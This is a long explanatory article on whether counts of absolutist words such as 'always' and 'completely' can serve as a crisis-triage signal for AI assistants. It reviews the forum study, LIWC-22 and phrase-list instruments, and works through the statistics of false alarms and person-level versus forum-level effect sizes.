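# Absolutist and all-or-nothing language as a crisis marker for AI triage

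## All-or-nothing language and crisis triage: the basic ideas

Absolutist words, such as "always", "nothing" and "completely", express totality without nuance. *In an absolute state* (Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone, 2018) found more of them on internet forums where people wrote about anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts than on other forums. The finding suggests a use in triage, the sorting of people by how urgently they need help. An AI assistant could count such words in what a user types and change its behaviour when the count is high. Unlike a hospital nurse, who does the sorting with the patient in the room, an assistant has only text, and often very little of it.

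Suppose one user writes, "I always burn everything. The rice is completely ruined and the whole flat smells. What can I cook instead tonight?" Another writes, "I have thought about it for some weeks and I think people would manage quite well without me. I feel calm now. I found a good home for the dog."

The first message has 20 words, and four of them ("always", "everything", "completely", "whole") are among the 19 that Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone counted. Its absolutist index, the percentage of its words that are absolutist, is 20%. Al-Mosaiwi (2018), in the doctoral thesis *The Impact of Absolute Thinking on Wellbeing*, puts the figure for ordinary language at about 1%. The second message has 30 words, none of them on the list, so its index is zero. A program that ranked the two users by index would put the cook first, but almost any human reader would put the other user first.

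### Absolute words, extreme words and the thinking behind them

All-or-nothing thinking, which psychologists also call dichotomous thinking, means judging things in two opposed categories with nothing between them, such as success or failure, or loved or worthless. Al-Mosaiwi treats it as one form of a broader absolutist style. The other form is the unconditional demand, the belief that something must be so whatever the circumstances.

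A list of absolutist words can flag sentences that express no all-or-nothing thinking and miss sentences that do. "The market opens every Tuesday" is flagged for the word "every", though it only describes a schedule. "Either I get the job or I'm a failure" scores zero because it contains no listed words, even though it is a clear dichotomy.

People also conflate "absolute" with "extreme" in everyday speech, and so did most of the psychological literature before Al-Mosaiwi's thesis. Others could be lonelier than someone who is "very lonely", but someone who is "completely alone" has reached the end of the scale. According to Al-Mosaiwi, an extreme belief leaves room for other positions and may even be right, whereas an absolute belief allows no alternative. The absolutist index therefore excludes "very", which is an extreme word. The distinction is hard to apply. Five expert judges who sorted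 candidate words for the forum study agreed well on which were absolute but hardly at all on which were extreme, and the researchers dropped the extreme category.

### Why clinicians expected a link with depression

Albert Ellis, an American psychologist, founded what became rational emotive behaviour therapy in the mid-1950s. He held that people make themselves ill with rigid demands. In his view, someone who wants to be loved, and is not, will be appropriately sad, but someone who believes they *must* be loved will end up depressed and self-hating. He traced other damaging beliefs, such as the habit of imagining catastrophes, to such demands. Ellis singled out the words "should", "ought" and "must", of which only "must" is on the 19-word list.

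Aaron Beck, who developed cognitive therapy in the 1960s, gave all-or-nothing thinking a smaller role. In his theory, depressed people hold negative views of themselves, the world and the future, and cognitive distortions, or habitual errors of thinking, keep those views going. Beck's 1976 list of distortions already included "absolutistic dichotomous thinking", alongside errors such as overgeneralisation and taking everything personally, according to *The Relationship between Depression Severity and Cognitive Errors*. Al-Mosaiwi, however, credits David Burns with adding all-or-nothing thinking to the list in 1989.

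The disagreement between Ellis and Beck bears directly on word counting. For Ellis the form of a thought does the harm, whatever the thought is about. For Beck the negative content matters too. A tally of "always" and "completely" registers form and ignores content, which makes it a better fit for Ellis's theory, and that is the theory with the weaker support. Al-Mosaiwi reports a 2004 review of 18 studies, by MacInnes, that found only a small association between irrational beliefs and distress and no evidence that demands lie at the root of the rest. (Defenders of Ellis's therapy dispute the conclusion, though they concede the second point.)

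Beck's side has many more trials behind it, and they leave little doubt that cognitive behavioural therapy helps people with depression. But a trial of the whole therapy cannot show which part of it worked. *Distorted thoughts as a mediator of depressive symptoms* (2023) followed 119 patients with moderate to severe depression for six months, and found that scores on a scale of distorted thoughts helped to account for their symptoms about three months into drug treatment. The scale covers pessimistic distortions in general, so the result supports Beck but does not isolate the effect of all-or-nothing thinking either. Al-Mosaiwi, surveying the field in 2018, thought it strange that so few studies had directly linked this kind of thinking to depression.

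### Extreme answers and relapse

The best-known attempt to separate form from content began with the question of why cognitive therapy works. *Prevention of relapse in residual depression by cognitive therapy* reports a British trial of patients who had only partly recovered from major depression. All of them took antidepressants, and about half also had cognitive therapy. Over 68 weeks, 29% of the patients who had the therapy relapsed, compared with 47% of those who did not.

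Teasdale, Scott and colleagues (2001), in *How does cognitive therapy prevent relapse in residual depression?*, looked for an explanation in five questionnaires that the 158 patients had filled in. How far patients agreed with depressive statements did not explain how therapy prevented relapse, though weaker agreement would have been the obvious explanation. On a questionnaire about the causes of good and bad events, patients who gave more depressive answers relapsed less.

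Al-Mosaiwi recounts that the researchers went back to the data and noticed that relapse was associated with answers at either end of the seven-point scale. The single strongest predictor was a seemingly cheerful answer, that the cause of a bad event "will never again be present". They then counted end-of-scale answers, such as "totally agree" and "totally disagree", on the other four questionnaires. Among patients who had given any such answer before treatment, 44% relapsed, compared with 17% of those who had given none. Answers one step in from the end ("agree very much") did not predict relapse, which Al-Mosaiwi cites as evidence that absolute and extreme are different things. The pattern is striking, but the researchers found it by exploring the data and then checked it on the same patients.

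Attempts to repeat this finding have had mixed results. According to Al-Mosaiwi's summary, Beevers and colleagues (2003) tracked 53 people who had improved after hospital treatment. The number of extreme answers did not predict whether symptoms came back, but the change in that number during treatment did. Petersen, Feldman and colleagues (2007), in *Extreme Response Style in Recurrent and Chronically Depressed Patients*, treated 384 outpatients with the antidepressant fluoxetine. Those who failed to respond had given extreme answers to 53% of the items at the start, compared with 30% for those who recovered fully. But among the 132 recovered patients who stayed in the study, extreme answers did not predict relapse. The researchers had raised everyone's dose by then, which may have made outcomes too similar to reveal a relationship. Ching and Dobson (2009) found no effect in 107 adults, and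 Jacobs and colleagues (2010) found none in 327 adolescents, few of whom relapsed.

Forand and DeRubeis (2014), in *Extreme response style and symptom return after depression treatment*, offered what seems the most convincing reason for the confusion, which is that some extreme answers are healthy. Someone who totally disagrees that asking a question makes one look inferior is well, but someone who totally disagrees that it is awful when important people disapprove may be putting on a front. They had clinical psychologists fill in the questionnaire as they would like a client to, and used the results to sort the extreme positive answers into sensible and suspect ones. In 104 patients who had responded to treatment, a surplus of suspect answers over sensible ones predicted relapse, but no ordinary count of extreme answers did. Brouwer, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Dysfunctional attitudes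 or extreme response style as predictors of depressive relapse*, found much the same in 255 patients. Higher scores on a similar index were associated with about twice the rate of relapse, although they ran several tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

An absolutist index is an ordinary count in this sense. It counts "I'm completely over it" and "I'm completely alone" the same. Ticking "totally agree" on a form also differs from writing "totally" in a sentence, and Petersen and colleagues called for tests of whether choosing the extreme options on a form reflects all-or-nothing thinking at all.

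### From a thinking style to an action

A gate is a rule that changes an assistant's behaviour once a score passes a threshold. If the absolutist index of a conversation rose above, say, 2%, the assistant might interrupt a recipe to ask whether the user is safe, show a crisis line number, or pass the conversation to a person.

Such a gate works only if several things are true. All-or-nothing thinking has to be more common in people in crisis, and it has to show up in particular words. A program has to count those words without including too many harmless uses. The count has to be informative about an individual, even though the evidence behind it may come from group averages. It also has to reflect that person's current danger, since a habit of speech can last for decades. Finally, the assistant's response has to leave the person better off than an ordinary reply would have.

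A difference between forums is relevant mainly to the early links. In *'All-or-Nothing' Thinking More Common in People with Anxiety, Depression, and Suicidal Ideation*, the Association for Psychological Science warned that the index cannot be used as a diagnostic or clinical tool, and quoted Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone's remark that people can use the language of depression without being depressed.

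"Danger" also needs defining. Depression is an illness that lasts weeks or longer, and many people who have it never think of suicide. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan, and it also occurs in people without depression. An attempt is an act, and most people with suicidal thoughts do not go on to make one. Most people who make an attempt survive. A marker of depression might therefore be a poor marker of ideation, and a marker of ideation might be useless for predicting attempts. Research on extreme answers gives little help here because its outcome was the return of depression, and Petersen and colleagues excluded anyone at serious risk of suicide, the people a crisis gate is for. Older work did find rigid thinking in suicidal patients, but mostly with questionnaires and laboratory tasks.

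### The arithmetic of a gate

An invented example can introduce the statistical terms that describe how well a gate works. Suppose people at risk write an average of 1.5 absolutist words per hundred, and everyone else averages 1.0. Suppose also that individual rates in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.5.

The effect size, or Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the averages divided by the spread: (1.5 − 1.0) / 0.5 = 1. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.8 or more large. The spread must be measured among individual people if the result is to help in judging a single user. Averages of whole forums usually vary much less than individuals do, so dividing the same half-point difference by the spread among forums would give a much larger *d*.

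The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen person at risk scores higher than a randomly chosen person not at risk. Guessing gives 0.5. If the two groups' scores form bell curves of equal width, the AUC is Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the effect size and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Here the AUC is 0.76, so in about a quarter of such pairs the person not at risk has the higher score.

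Now set the gate at 1.5. Half of the people at risk score above it, so its sensitivity, the share of people at risk whom it flags, is 50%. About 16% of the others score above it as well, so its specificity, the share of people not at risk whom it leaves alone, is 84%. What happens next depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people the assistant screens. If it is 1%, then among 10,000 users:

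| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 1,571 | 1,621 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 8,329 | 8,379 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 1,571 flagged people who are not at risk are false alarms, and the 50 people at risk whom the gate does not flag are misses. The positive predictive value, meaning the share of flagged people who are at risk, is 50 out of 1,621, or about 3%. Lowering the gate to 1.0 would catch 84 of the 100 people at risk, but it would also produce 4,950 false alarms, and the positive predictive value would fall below 2%. In a clinic where one person in five is at risk, the original gate of 1.5 would have a positive predictive value of about 44%, with the same words and effect size.

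## How absolutist language is counted

The calculations for a gate use each person's rate of absolutist words. Measuring that rate requires deciding which words to count, what to divide the count by, and how to treat negated phrases such as "not completely". Researchers have made these choices differently, so a message that scores high on one instrument can score zero on another.

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone credit Ertel (1985) with the first text analysis of this kind, a measure of dogmatism that a reader applied by hand. They also cite Cohen (2012), who later used a program to measure "cognitive rigidity" in students' stories about their own lives.

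### The 19-word dictionary

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone began by brainstorming more than 300 absolutist words, along with 200 words that leave room for degree, such as "rather", "somewhat" and "likely". Many proved too rare to be worth counting. After a trial on pilot data they kept the 22 most frequent absolutist words and 43 of the others, a cutoff that Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone describe as mostly arbitrary. Two clinical psychologists and three linguists then sorted the 65 words. Most of these judges did not consider "anything", "need" and "needed" absolute, which left 19 words:

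*absolutely, all, always, complete, completely, constant, constantly, definitely, entire, ever, every, everyone, everything, full, must, never, nothing, totally, whole*

The judges agreed with one another 96% of the time, and with the researchers' own sorting between 83% and 94% of the time. Some of that agreement would have come about by luck. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

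If judges had sorted the words at random, but in the researchers' proportions of 22 to 43, they would have agreed about 55% of the time. On that assumption, 96% agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.9, which is very high. But the judges sorted words from a list, without context. They could all agree that "whole" expresses totality, but a count of the word would also include its use in "whole milk".

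The list also oddly omits "nobody", "no one" and "none" though it includes "nothing", so "nothing helps" counts as absolutist but "nobody cares" does not.

To turn a count into an index, the researchers divided by the length of the text and took out some obvious mistakes:

absolutist index = 100 × (*a* − *f*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of words in the text, *a* is the number of listed words, and *f* is the number of those that occur in phrases known to be misleading. These phrases are negations ("not completely"), qualifications ("almost completely") and greetings ("hello everyone"). A 200-word post with five listed words, one of them in "almost completely", has an index of 100 × (5 − 1) / 200, or 2%, compared with 2.5% without the correction.

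The correction works only for phrases on the second list. The "everything" in "I don't think everything is lost" is still counted, because the negation comes too early in the sentence. A rule that discounted any listed word after "not" would wrongly discount the "ever" in "I will not ever get better", which is just as absolute as "I will never get better".

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone assume that the remaining errors fall equally on all the groups they compared. That assumption is fair when comparing forums, because equal errors largely cancel out, but nothing cancels an error in the count for one user's message.

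Absolutist words are now easy to count, even in speech. *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression* (Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues, 2026) applied a German translation of the list to voice recordings transcribed by speech-recognition software. In a random sample of 50 recordings, the automatic counts correlated with manual counts at 0.93. This is good evidence that software can pick out the listed words, but the counts don't show what the speakers meant by them.

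### The all-or-none category in LIWC-22

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone counted absolutist words with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that psychologists first developed in the 1990s. It looks up each word of a text in a dictionary and reports what percentage of the text falls into each category. For the forum study, they used the 2015 version and had to supply their own list of absolutist words. The current version, LIWC-22, has more than 12,000 dictionary entries and over 100 categories. Its "all-or-none" category has 35 entries, including "all", "no", "never" and "always".

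LIWC-22 separates its all-or-none category from "certitude", which covers words people use to insist that they are sure, such as "really", "actually" and "of course". For example, "Of course I'm fine, really" scores only on certitude, while "I never sleep" scores only on all-or-none. The 19-word dictionary does not make this distinction. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone define absolutist words by totality of either size or probability, so their list includes both "entire" and "definitely".

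In the program's manual, Boyd and colleagues (2022) give two figures for the internal consistency of the all-or-none category, 0.37 and 0.88. By the usual standards for questionnaires, 0.37 is poor and 0.88 is good.

Internal consistency is the degree to which the items in a scale rise and fall together. On a depression questionnaire, people who report poor sleep also tend to report low energy, which suggests that the two questions tap the same thing. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha:

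α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

where *k* is the number of items. If the items have nothing to do with one another, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero.

The 0.37 is Cronbach's alpha, with each dictionary entry as an item and its rate of use in a text as the score. The 0.88 comes from the Kuder–Richardson formula (KR-20), the same calculation for yes-or-no items. Each entry is scored only on whether it appears in a text, so one "never" counts the same as nine.

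Rates of single words are erratic because writers, unlike people answering a questionnaire, have no reason to give much the same answer several times. Someone who has written "I never sleep" has no need to add "I am always awake". Recording only whether each word appears removes some of this noise, which is one reason for the higher figure of 0.88. Text length probably accounts for some of it too. A longer text is more likely to contain each word on the list, so in a collection of texts of different lengths, the yes-or-no items will correlate even if none of the writers has an absolutist style.

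The 35 entries correlate only weakly with one another on either measure. If they all vary to the same degree, an alpha of 0.37 implies an average correlation of about 0.02 between any two entries, and a KR-20 of 0.88 implies about 0.17. With 35 entries and a long text, weak correlations can add up to a usable total. But a chat message may contain one entry or none, so its score depends on whether the user happened to type that particular word.

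### Phrase lists for cognitive distortions

Counting short phrases preserves a little of the grammar that is lost when counting single words. *Depressed individuals express more distorted thinking on social media* (Bathina, ten Thij and colleagues, 2020) lists 241 words and phrases of up to five words, covering 12 kinds of cognitive distortion, which a panel of nine experts approved. "Everyone thinks" counts as mind-reading, "will never end" as catastrophising, and "I am a" as labelling, because a sentence like "I am a loser" is hard to write without it.

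Bathina and colleagues call all-or-nothing thinking "dichotomous reasoning", and most of the 23 entries on their list for it are single words. The list includes "always", "never" and "nobody", but also "only", "ever", "perfect", "worthless", "the best" and "the worst". The researchers knew that words such as "nobody" and "everybody" are common in ordinary language, but kept them because they correspond so closely to this kind of thinking.

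Fewer than half of Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone's 19 words are on this list. Bathina and colleagues put "completely" under overgeneralising and "must" under "should" statements, and they count "total" only within phrases such as "a total", as in "a total loser". They also include strongly positive or negative words, such as "perfect" and "worthless", which Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone avoided because they wanted to measure the form of a thought rather than its content. Both teams drew on cognitive therapy and consulted specialists, so the small overlap suggests that there is no obvious correct list.

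The scoring differs too. A tweet gets 1 if it contains any phrase on the list and 0 if it contains none, however many matches there are. A person's score is the share of their tweets that match:

*P*(*u*) = number of user *u*'s tweets with at least one match / number of user *u*'s tweets

Bathina and colleagues calculated this only for people with at least 150 tweets. Among tweets by randomly chosen users, 13.9% matched the all-or-nothing list and 18.4% matched any of the 241 phrases, so about three-quarters of the matching tweets contained a phrase from this one short list.

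A yes-or-no score suits tweets because they are all short. If each word in a text had a 1% chance of being on the list, independently of the others, a 20-word text would have an 18% chance of containing at least one match, and a 200-word text would have an 87% chance. An assistant that scored messages this way would flag nearly everyone who wrote at length.

### Three messages scored by hand

The following invented messages show how the instruments come apart.

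- **Shop:** "The shop is always closed on Sundays, and on Mondays not everything is fresh."
- **Father:** "If I can't be a good father then I'm no father. The children deserve better."
- **Gig:** "That was the best gig ever. Only the drummer was off, and he was literally the worst."

The LIWC-22 column counts only the four entries named above ("all", "no", "never" and "always"), so the program itself might give higher scores.

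| Message | 19-word index | LIWC-22 all-or-none | Phrase list | All-or-nothing thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 7.1% (1 of 14 words) | at least 7.1% | match | No |
| Father | 0% (0 of 15) | at least 6.7% | no match | Yes |
| Gig | 5.9% (1 of 17) | 0% or more | match | No |

In the shop message, the correction removes "not everything", which would otherwise have doubled the index to 14.3%, but "always" still counts. The gig message has four matches on the phrase list ("the best", "ever", "only" and "the worst"). Bathina and colleagues, who made the list, note that people use expressions such as "literally the worst" to show dismay without any distorted thinking.

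Both the 19-word dictionary and the phrase list miss the father's dichotomy. LIWC-22 picks it up, but only because of the word "no", which would also count in "there's no milk".

### Errors that come from context

Thousands of studies have used LIWC, but independent checks of its output are rare. In *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective* (2025), the forensic linguists Hunter and Grant ran 2,771 words posted by eight users of a white nationalist forum through LIWC-22 and checked the results by hand for 15 categories. They measured precision, the share of the words LIWC placed in a category that belonged there, and recall, the share of the words belonging in a category that LIWC placed there.

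Precision was lowest for auxiliary verbs, at 49.6%. The program treats "have" as an auxiliary whether it helps another verb ("I have eaten") or stands alone ("I have a dog"). Recall was lowest for anger, where the program counted 10 of the 24 words that Hunter and Grant thought belonged. The dictionary also had gaps. It listed "loser" under power, for example, but not "lost". Phrase matching, which should have helped, also caused errors. The program treated "weren't all" as a single phrase and filed it under cognition, so it didn't count "weren't" as a verb.

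Hunter and Grant did not test the all-or-none category separately. They tested the broader cognition category that contains it, which had a precision of 98.5% and a recall of 88.5%. These results are limited evidence that all-or-none words are counted accurately. If absolutist words make up about 1% of ordinary language, as Al-Mosaiwi estimates, the sample would have held only about 28 of them, among the 406 words that the program assigned to cognition. Hunter and Grant were also checking whether a word was used in the sense that its category requires. The "always" in "always closed on Sundays" would presumably pass that check because it has its normal meaning, but it would be a false alarm for a crisis gate.

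LIWC's developers reply that such errors matter less as the amount of text grows. Someone who writes "mad" to mean "enthusiastic" will probably use other positive words nearby, so the totals will be about right. Hunter and Grant doubt this because the errors they found were frequent and consistent across writers. Their doubt seems justified for absolutist words, since many of the errors are not random but depend on what a person is doing. Someone who spends an evening writing a melodrama with an assistant will produce thousands of words, and the extra text will not correct the score.

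Some errors come from words with several senses. "Complete the form", "a full tank" and "you must be tired" all contain listed words, and so do fixed expressions such as "never mind", "after all" and "ever since". Adding phrases to the subtraction list can prevent many of these errors.

Exaggeration is harder to handle because the words have their absolute sense but the speaker doesn't mean them literally. A teenager who writes that they are "completely dead" after football practice means that they are tired. Sarcasm reverses the meaning, as when someone with a flat tyre writes, "Perfect, everything is going so well." No list of phrases can detect this, since another user could write the same words sincerely.

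In quotation and fiction, the words may be sincere but belong to someone else. "My ex used to tell me I always ruin everything" reports another person's all-or-nothing judgement, which the user may reject or have come to believe. LIWC cannot identify who holds a view, one of the limits that Hunter and Grant stress. A novelist who asks for a despairing monologue may feel well, but a filter that ignored all fiction would also miss a user who found it easier to describe their own despair through a character.

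Finally, an absolute statement can be literally true. "Nobody has phoned me since March" might be an overgeneralisation, or it might be accurate. If it is accurate, it is not a cognitive distortion, but the person who wrote it may need help more than someone who was exaggerating.

Hunter and Grant corrected misspellings before running the program, as its manual instructs, because it cannot match words it does not recognise. An assistant that counted words would also have to correct spellings such as "nvr" and "evrything", or it would miss absolutist words from people who type fast or badly.

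### Classifiers and language models

Instead of counting listed words, a program can classify the whole message. A classifier learns to do this from a large number of sentences that people have labeled, for instance as all-or-nothing thinking, some other distortion, or neither. A neural network converts each sentence into a list of numbers that depends on all its words and their order, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the human labels. The trained network then returns a probability for each label when given a new sentence. A large language model can do this without special training if its instructions contain a definition and perhaps a few examples, and it can also give a reason for its answer.

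Bauer and colleagues used both approaches side by side. They counted absolutist words with a spreadsheet, but they used a neural network to sort the same transcripts into positive, negative and neutral, because the tone of a statement depends on more than a list of words. (That network had learned from German reviews and comments on social media, which are a long way from people describing their moods aloud.)

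A current language model would probably classify all three messages in the table correctly. It can distinguish opening hours from despair, and it can detect the father's dichotomy, which contains no listed word. But a word count gives the same result every time, and anyone can see which words produced it. A language model's label can change with the wording of its instructions, and any explanation it generates may not be what produced the label.

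The harder problem is deciding what counts as a correct label. The five judges who sorted words for the 19-word dictionary had an easier task than someone who has to decide whether a stranger's sentence is distorted. Bathina and colleagues point out that therapists often need several conversations with a client to uncover distorted thoughts. A therapist can also ask whether anybody has in fact phoned since March, while an annotator with a single message has to guess.

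Disagreement between annotators limits any score. Suppose two people label the same 1,000 messages and each marks 100 as all-or-nothing thinking, but only 60 messages are marked by both. They agree on 920 messages, or 92%, but they would have agreed on about 82% if each had marked 100 at random. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

If developers tested a classifier as good as the second annotator against the first annotator's labels, its precision and recall would both be 60%. A classifier that scored 95% on the same test would have learned the first annotator's habits, and there would be no reason to trust it more than the second annotator on the 80 messages where the two annotators disagreed. A published accuracy figure for this task therefore means little without a measure of agreement between the annotators, preferably for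 all-or-nothing thinking alone and on messages like the ones an assistant receives.

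## The forum study and the size of its effect

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone labelled each person by the forum where they posted, so they did not need annotators to decide which sentences were distorted. Anyone who started a discussion on a depression forum went into the depression group. The researchers checked that writers claimed to belong there, but did not assess anybody's mental health.

Labelling by forum let the researchers collect a lot of text. They searched Google for phrases such as "asthma forums" and chose popular, moderated sites from the results. This gave them 63 English-language forums with more than 6,400 members. They aimed to copy 30,000 words from each forum, but seven were too small and supplied between 10,000 and 30,000. They used only posts that opened a discussion. Each post had to contain at least 100 words of continuous prose, and its author had to be writing on their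 own behalf. If someone had written several such posts, the researchers joined them into one text. The average forum supplied text from about 100 people, with a few hundred words from each.

In a small 2002 study, Fekete compared forums on suicide, depression and anxiety with a single journalism forum and found differences in 13 language features, including negations and dichotomous expressions. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone wanted more text and much better controls.

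### Absolutist words on 63 forums

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone's main study compared anxiety, depression and suicidal ideation forums with 19 control forums. Seven of the controls were general sites, including two for women, two for men, one for students and one for pensioners. The other 12 were for people with asthma, diabetes or cancer, so the control group included many people who were ill or frightened. As they had predicted, absolutist words were more common on all three kinds of mental health forum than on the control forums, and most common on the suicidal ideation forums.

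They then tried to separate absolutist thinking from distress in general. Earlier research had repeatedly linked all-or-nothing thinking to eating disorders and to borderline personality disorder (BPD), a condition that involves unstable moods and relationships, but there was less evidence of a link with schizophrenia or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). If the index reflects a way of thinking, it should be higher on the BPD and eating disorder forums, even though people on all four kinds of forum are suffering. It was higher, but the gap between the eating disorder and PTSD forums could have been due to chance.

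A third study covered "recovery" sections of the depression and suicidal ideation forums, where people who feel better describe their progress and encourage others.

The table gives the mean absolutist index for each group, followed by two standard deviations. The member standard deviation, from the article, measures how much individual people differed from one another. The forum standard deviation, from Al-Mosaiwi's thesis, measures how much the forums' averages differed.

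| Group | Forums | Members | Mean index | SD, members | SD, forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 19 | 2,373 | 0.97% | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Anxiety | 6 | 597 | 1.45% | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Depression | 6 | 529 | 1.45% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Suicidal ideation | 4 | 368 | 1.80% | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| PTSD | 6 | 534 | 1.13% | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Schizophrenia | 6 | 591 | 1.14% | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| BPD | 4 | 326 | 1.47% | 1.01 | 0.12 |
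| Eating disorders | 5 | 547 | 1.25% | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Recovery | 7 | 558 | 1.31% | 0.95 | 0.14 |

At these averages, a 300-word post would contain about five absolutist words on a suicidal ideation forum and about three on a control forum.

### Telling forums apart and telling people apart

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone report effect sizes above 3 for all three groups in the main study. For suicidal ideation against control, *d* was 4.56. If that figure described individuals, a randomly chosen member of a suicidal ideation forum would have a higher index than a randomly chosen control member more than 999 times in 1,000.

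But the figure describes forums. Al-Mosaiwi explains in the thesis that rare words cannot be measured reliably for single members, so the analysis treats each forum as one subject. The effect size comes from the formula

*d* = 2*t* / √*df*

Here *t* is the difference between two groups divided by the uncertainty in that difference, and *df* (degrees of freedom) is roughly the number of independent observations. In the comparison of suicidal ideation with control, *t* was 12.43, so a *d* of 4.56 implies a *df* of about 30. That fits the 35 forums in the main study and is far below its 3,867 members.

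Forum averages vary less than individual scores do. The standard deviation of an average is the standard deviation among individuals divided by the square root of their number. The depression forums had about 88 members each on average, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.00, so chance differences in who posted should give the forum averages a standard deviation of about 1.00 / √88, or 0.11. The figure in the thesis is 0.10, so the depression forums differed from one another no more than random samples from a single pool of people would. With four times as many members per forum, the spread would have halved and *d* would have roughly doubled, although the members would have been no more distinctive.

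Treating forums as the subjects is a sensible way to ask whether the groups differ at all, because people on the same site may pick up one another's habits. An assistant, however, has to judge one user at a time. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone do not give person-level effects for the main study, but their means and standard deviations are enough to work them out:

*d* = (difference between means) / √((SD₁² + SD₂²) / 2)

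The means for suicidal ideation and control differ by 1.80 − 0.97 = 0.83, and the combined standard deviation is √((1.04² + 0.85²) / 2) = 0.95. The person-level effect, *d*, is therefore 0.83 / 0.95, or about 0.87, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.73 under the formula from the first section, Φ(*d*/√2).

| Comparison | Forum-level *d* | Person-level *d* | AUC for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation against control | 4.56 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
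| Depression against control | 3.14 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Suicidal ideation against depression | 1.71 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| BPD against PTSD | 1.93 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Recovery against control | 2.02 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

The last two rows confirm that these are two different measures, since both figures are published for those comparisons. For BPD against PTSD, Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone give 0.36 in the article and Al-Mosaiwi gives 1.93 in the thesis, with the same means. The article switches from forum-level effects in the main study to person-level effects in the other two studies. It contains eight person-level effects, and dividing the difference in means by the members' standard deviations reproduces all eight to within 0.01.

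The article includes both kinds of effect size for the comparison between BPD and PTSD forums. To check that no single forum was responsible for the BPD result, Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone repeated the analysis four times, leaving out a different BPD forum each time. The effect against PTSD ranged from 1.25 to 1.91. Leaving out one forum could hardly raise an effect of 0.36 to at least 1.25 every time, so they must have used the forum-level measure for this check.

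*Expression of Editorial Concern, Correction of Conflict of Interest and Affiliation* describes a similar discrepancy in a health study, where the researchers had in places used standard errors, which shrink as a sample grows, instead of standard deviations. After the correction, the effect size for depression fell from 4.4 to 0.44. Al-Mosaiwi used forums deliberately, and the thesis explains the choice, but a reader who takes 4.56 as an effect size for individual people will be misled in much the same way.

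An AUC of 0.73 is well above chance, but it comes from the most favourable comparison in the table. For judging whether a user with suspected depression is also suicidal, the AUC would be about 0.60. Even that difference may be unreliable, since Al-Mosaiwi did not find it on German, French or Russian forums.

These person-level figures are approximate. The formula for the AUC assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but these are skewed because they can't fall below zero. Some of the spread among members is also noise from counting a few words in a short text, and longer samples would reduce it. The labels are rough too, since some people on the control forums were surely depressed, and some on the suicidal ideation forums may not have been suicidal when they wrote. Such errors usually make two groups look more alike than they are, so the index might separate properly diagnosed groups better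 than it separates these forums. It might also do worse if part of the difference comes from the sites and their users rather than from suicidal thoughts.

Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone did not try to predict or identify anything about a particular person, but later papers have tended to describe their result as though they had. *Predicting Mental Health Status in Remote and Rural Farming Communities* cites evidence that absolutist words "may predict suicidal ideation better" than negative emotion words or first-person pronouns, and *Linguistic features and psychological states* calls absolutist words effective in identifying mental disorders.

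### How specific the words are

The article's title calls absolutist words a marker "specific to" anxiety, depression and suicidal ideation. That is hard to accept given the second study, in which the BPD forums had an index of 1.47%, marginally above the depression forums, and the eating disorder forums were also well above the controls. Even the PTSD and schizophrenia forums, which represented conditions with little absolutist thinking, averaged higher than the controls, although the person-level effect for PTSD is only about 0.2.

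The cancer forums are better evidence that the index measures something other than distress. They scored no higher than the other controls, although many people with cancer are anxious or depressed. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone suggest that someone with a brain tumour has an obvious reason to be afraid and does not need an absolutist outlook to feel that way. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They also found no significant difference among the control groups and concluded that the index depends very little on what people are writing about. With only 19 forums, though, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

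The comparison of BPD and eating disorders with PTSD and schizophrenia is valid only if people on all of these forums were about equally distressed. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone checked this by counting negative emotion words, which made up 3.7% of the text on the BPD and eating disorder forums and 3.5% on the others. But in the main study they argued that negative emotion words track severity poorly, because the suicidal ideation forums did not have the most. If so, similar percentages are weak evidence of similar distress.

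The main study's counts of other words are more useful for judging a crisis marker. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone ran all 73 standard LIWC word lists on the same posts. All effects below are at forum level, and a negative figure means the words were less common on the suicidal ideation forums.

| Words | Depression against control | Suicidal ideation against control | Suicidal ideation against depression |
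|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutist | 3.14 | 4.56 | 1.71 |
| Death | 2.42 | 8.08 | 5.28 |
| Swearing | 0.98 | 2.55 | 1.50 |
| Negative emotion | 4.36 | 3.56 | −0.05 |
| All pronouns | 2.56 | 2.90 | 0.65 |
| "I", "me", "my" | 1.95 | 1.88 | 0.21 |

Absolutist words did better than pronouns in every column, which was surprising because earlier research had treated pronouns, especially "I", as the best sign of depression among words with little content of their own. In this study, "I" was almost as common on the depression forums as on the suicidal ideation forums.

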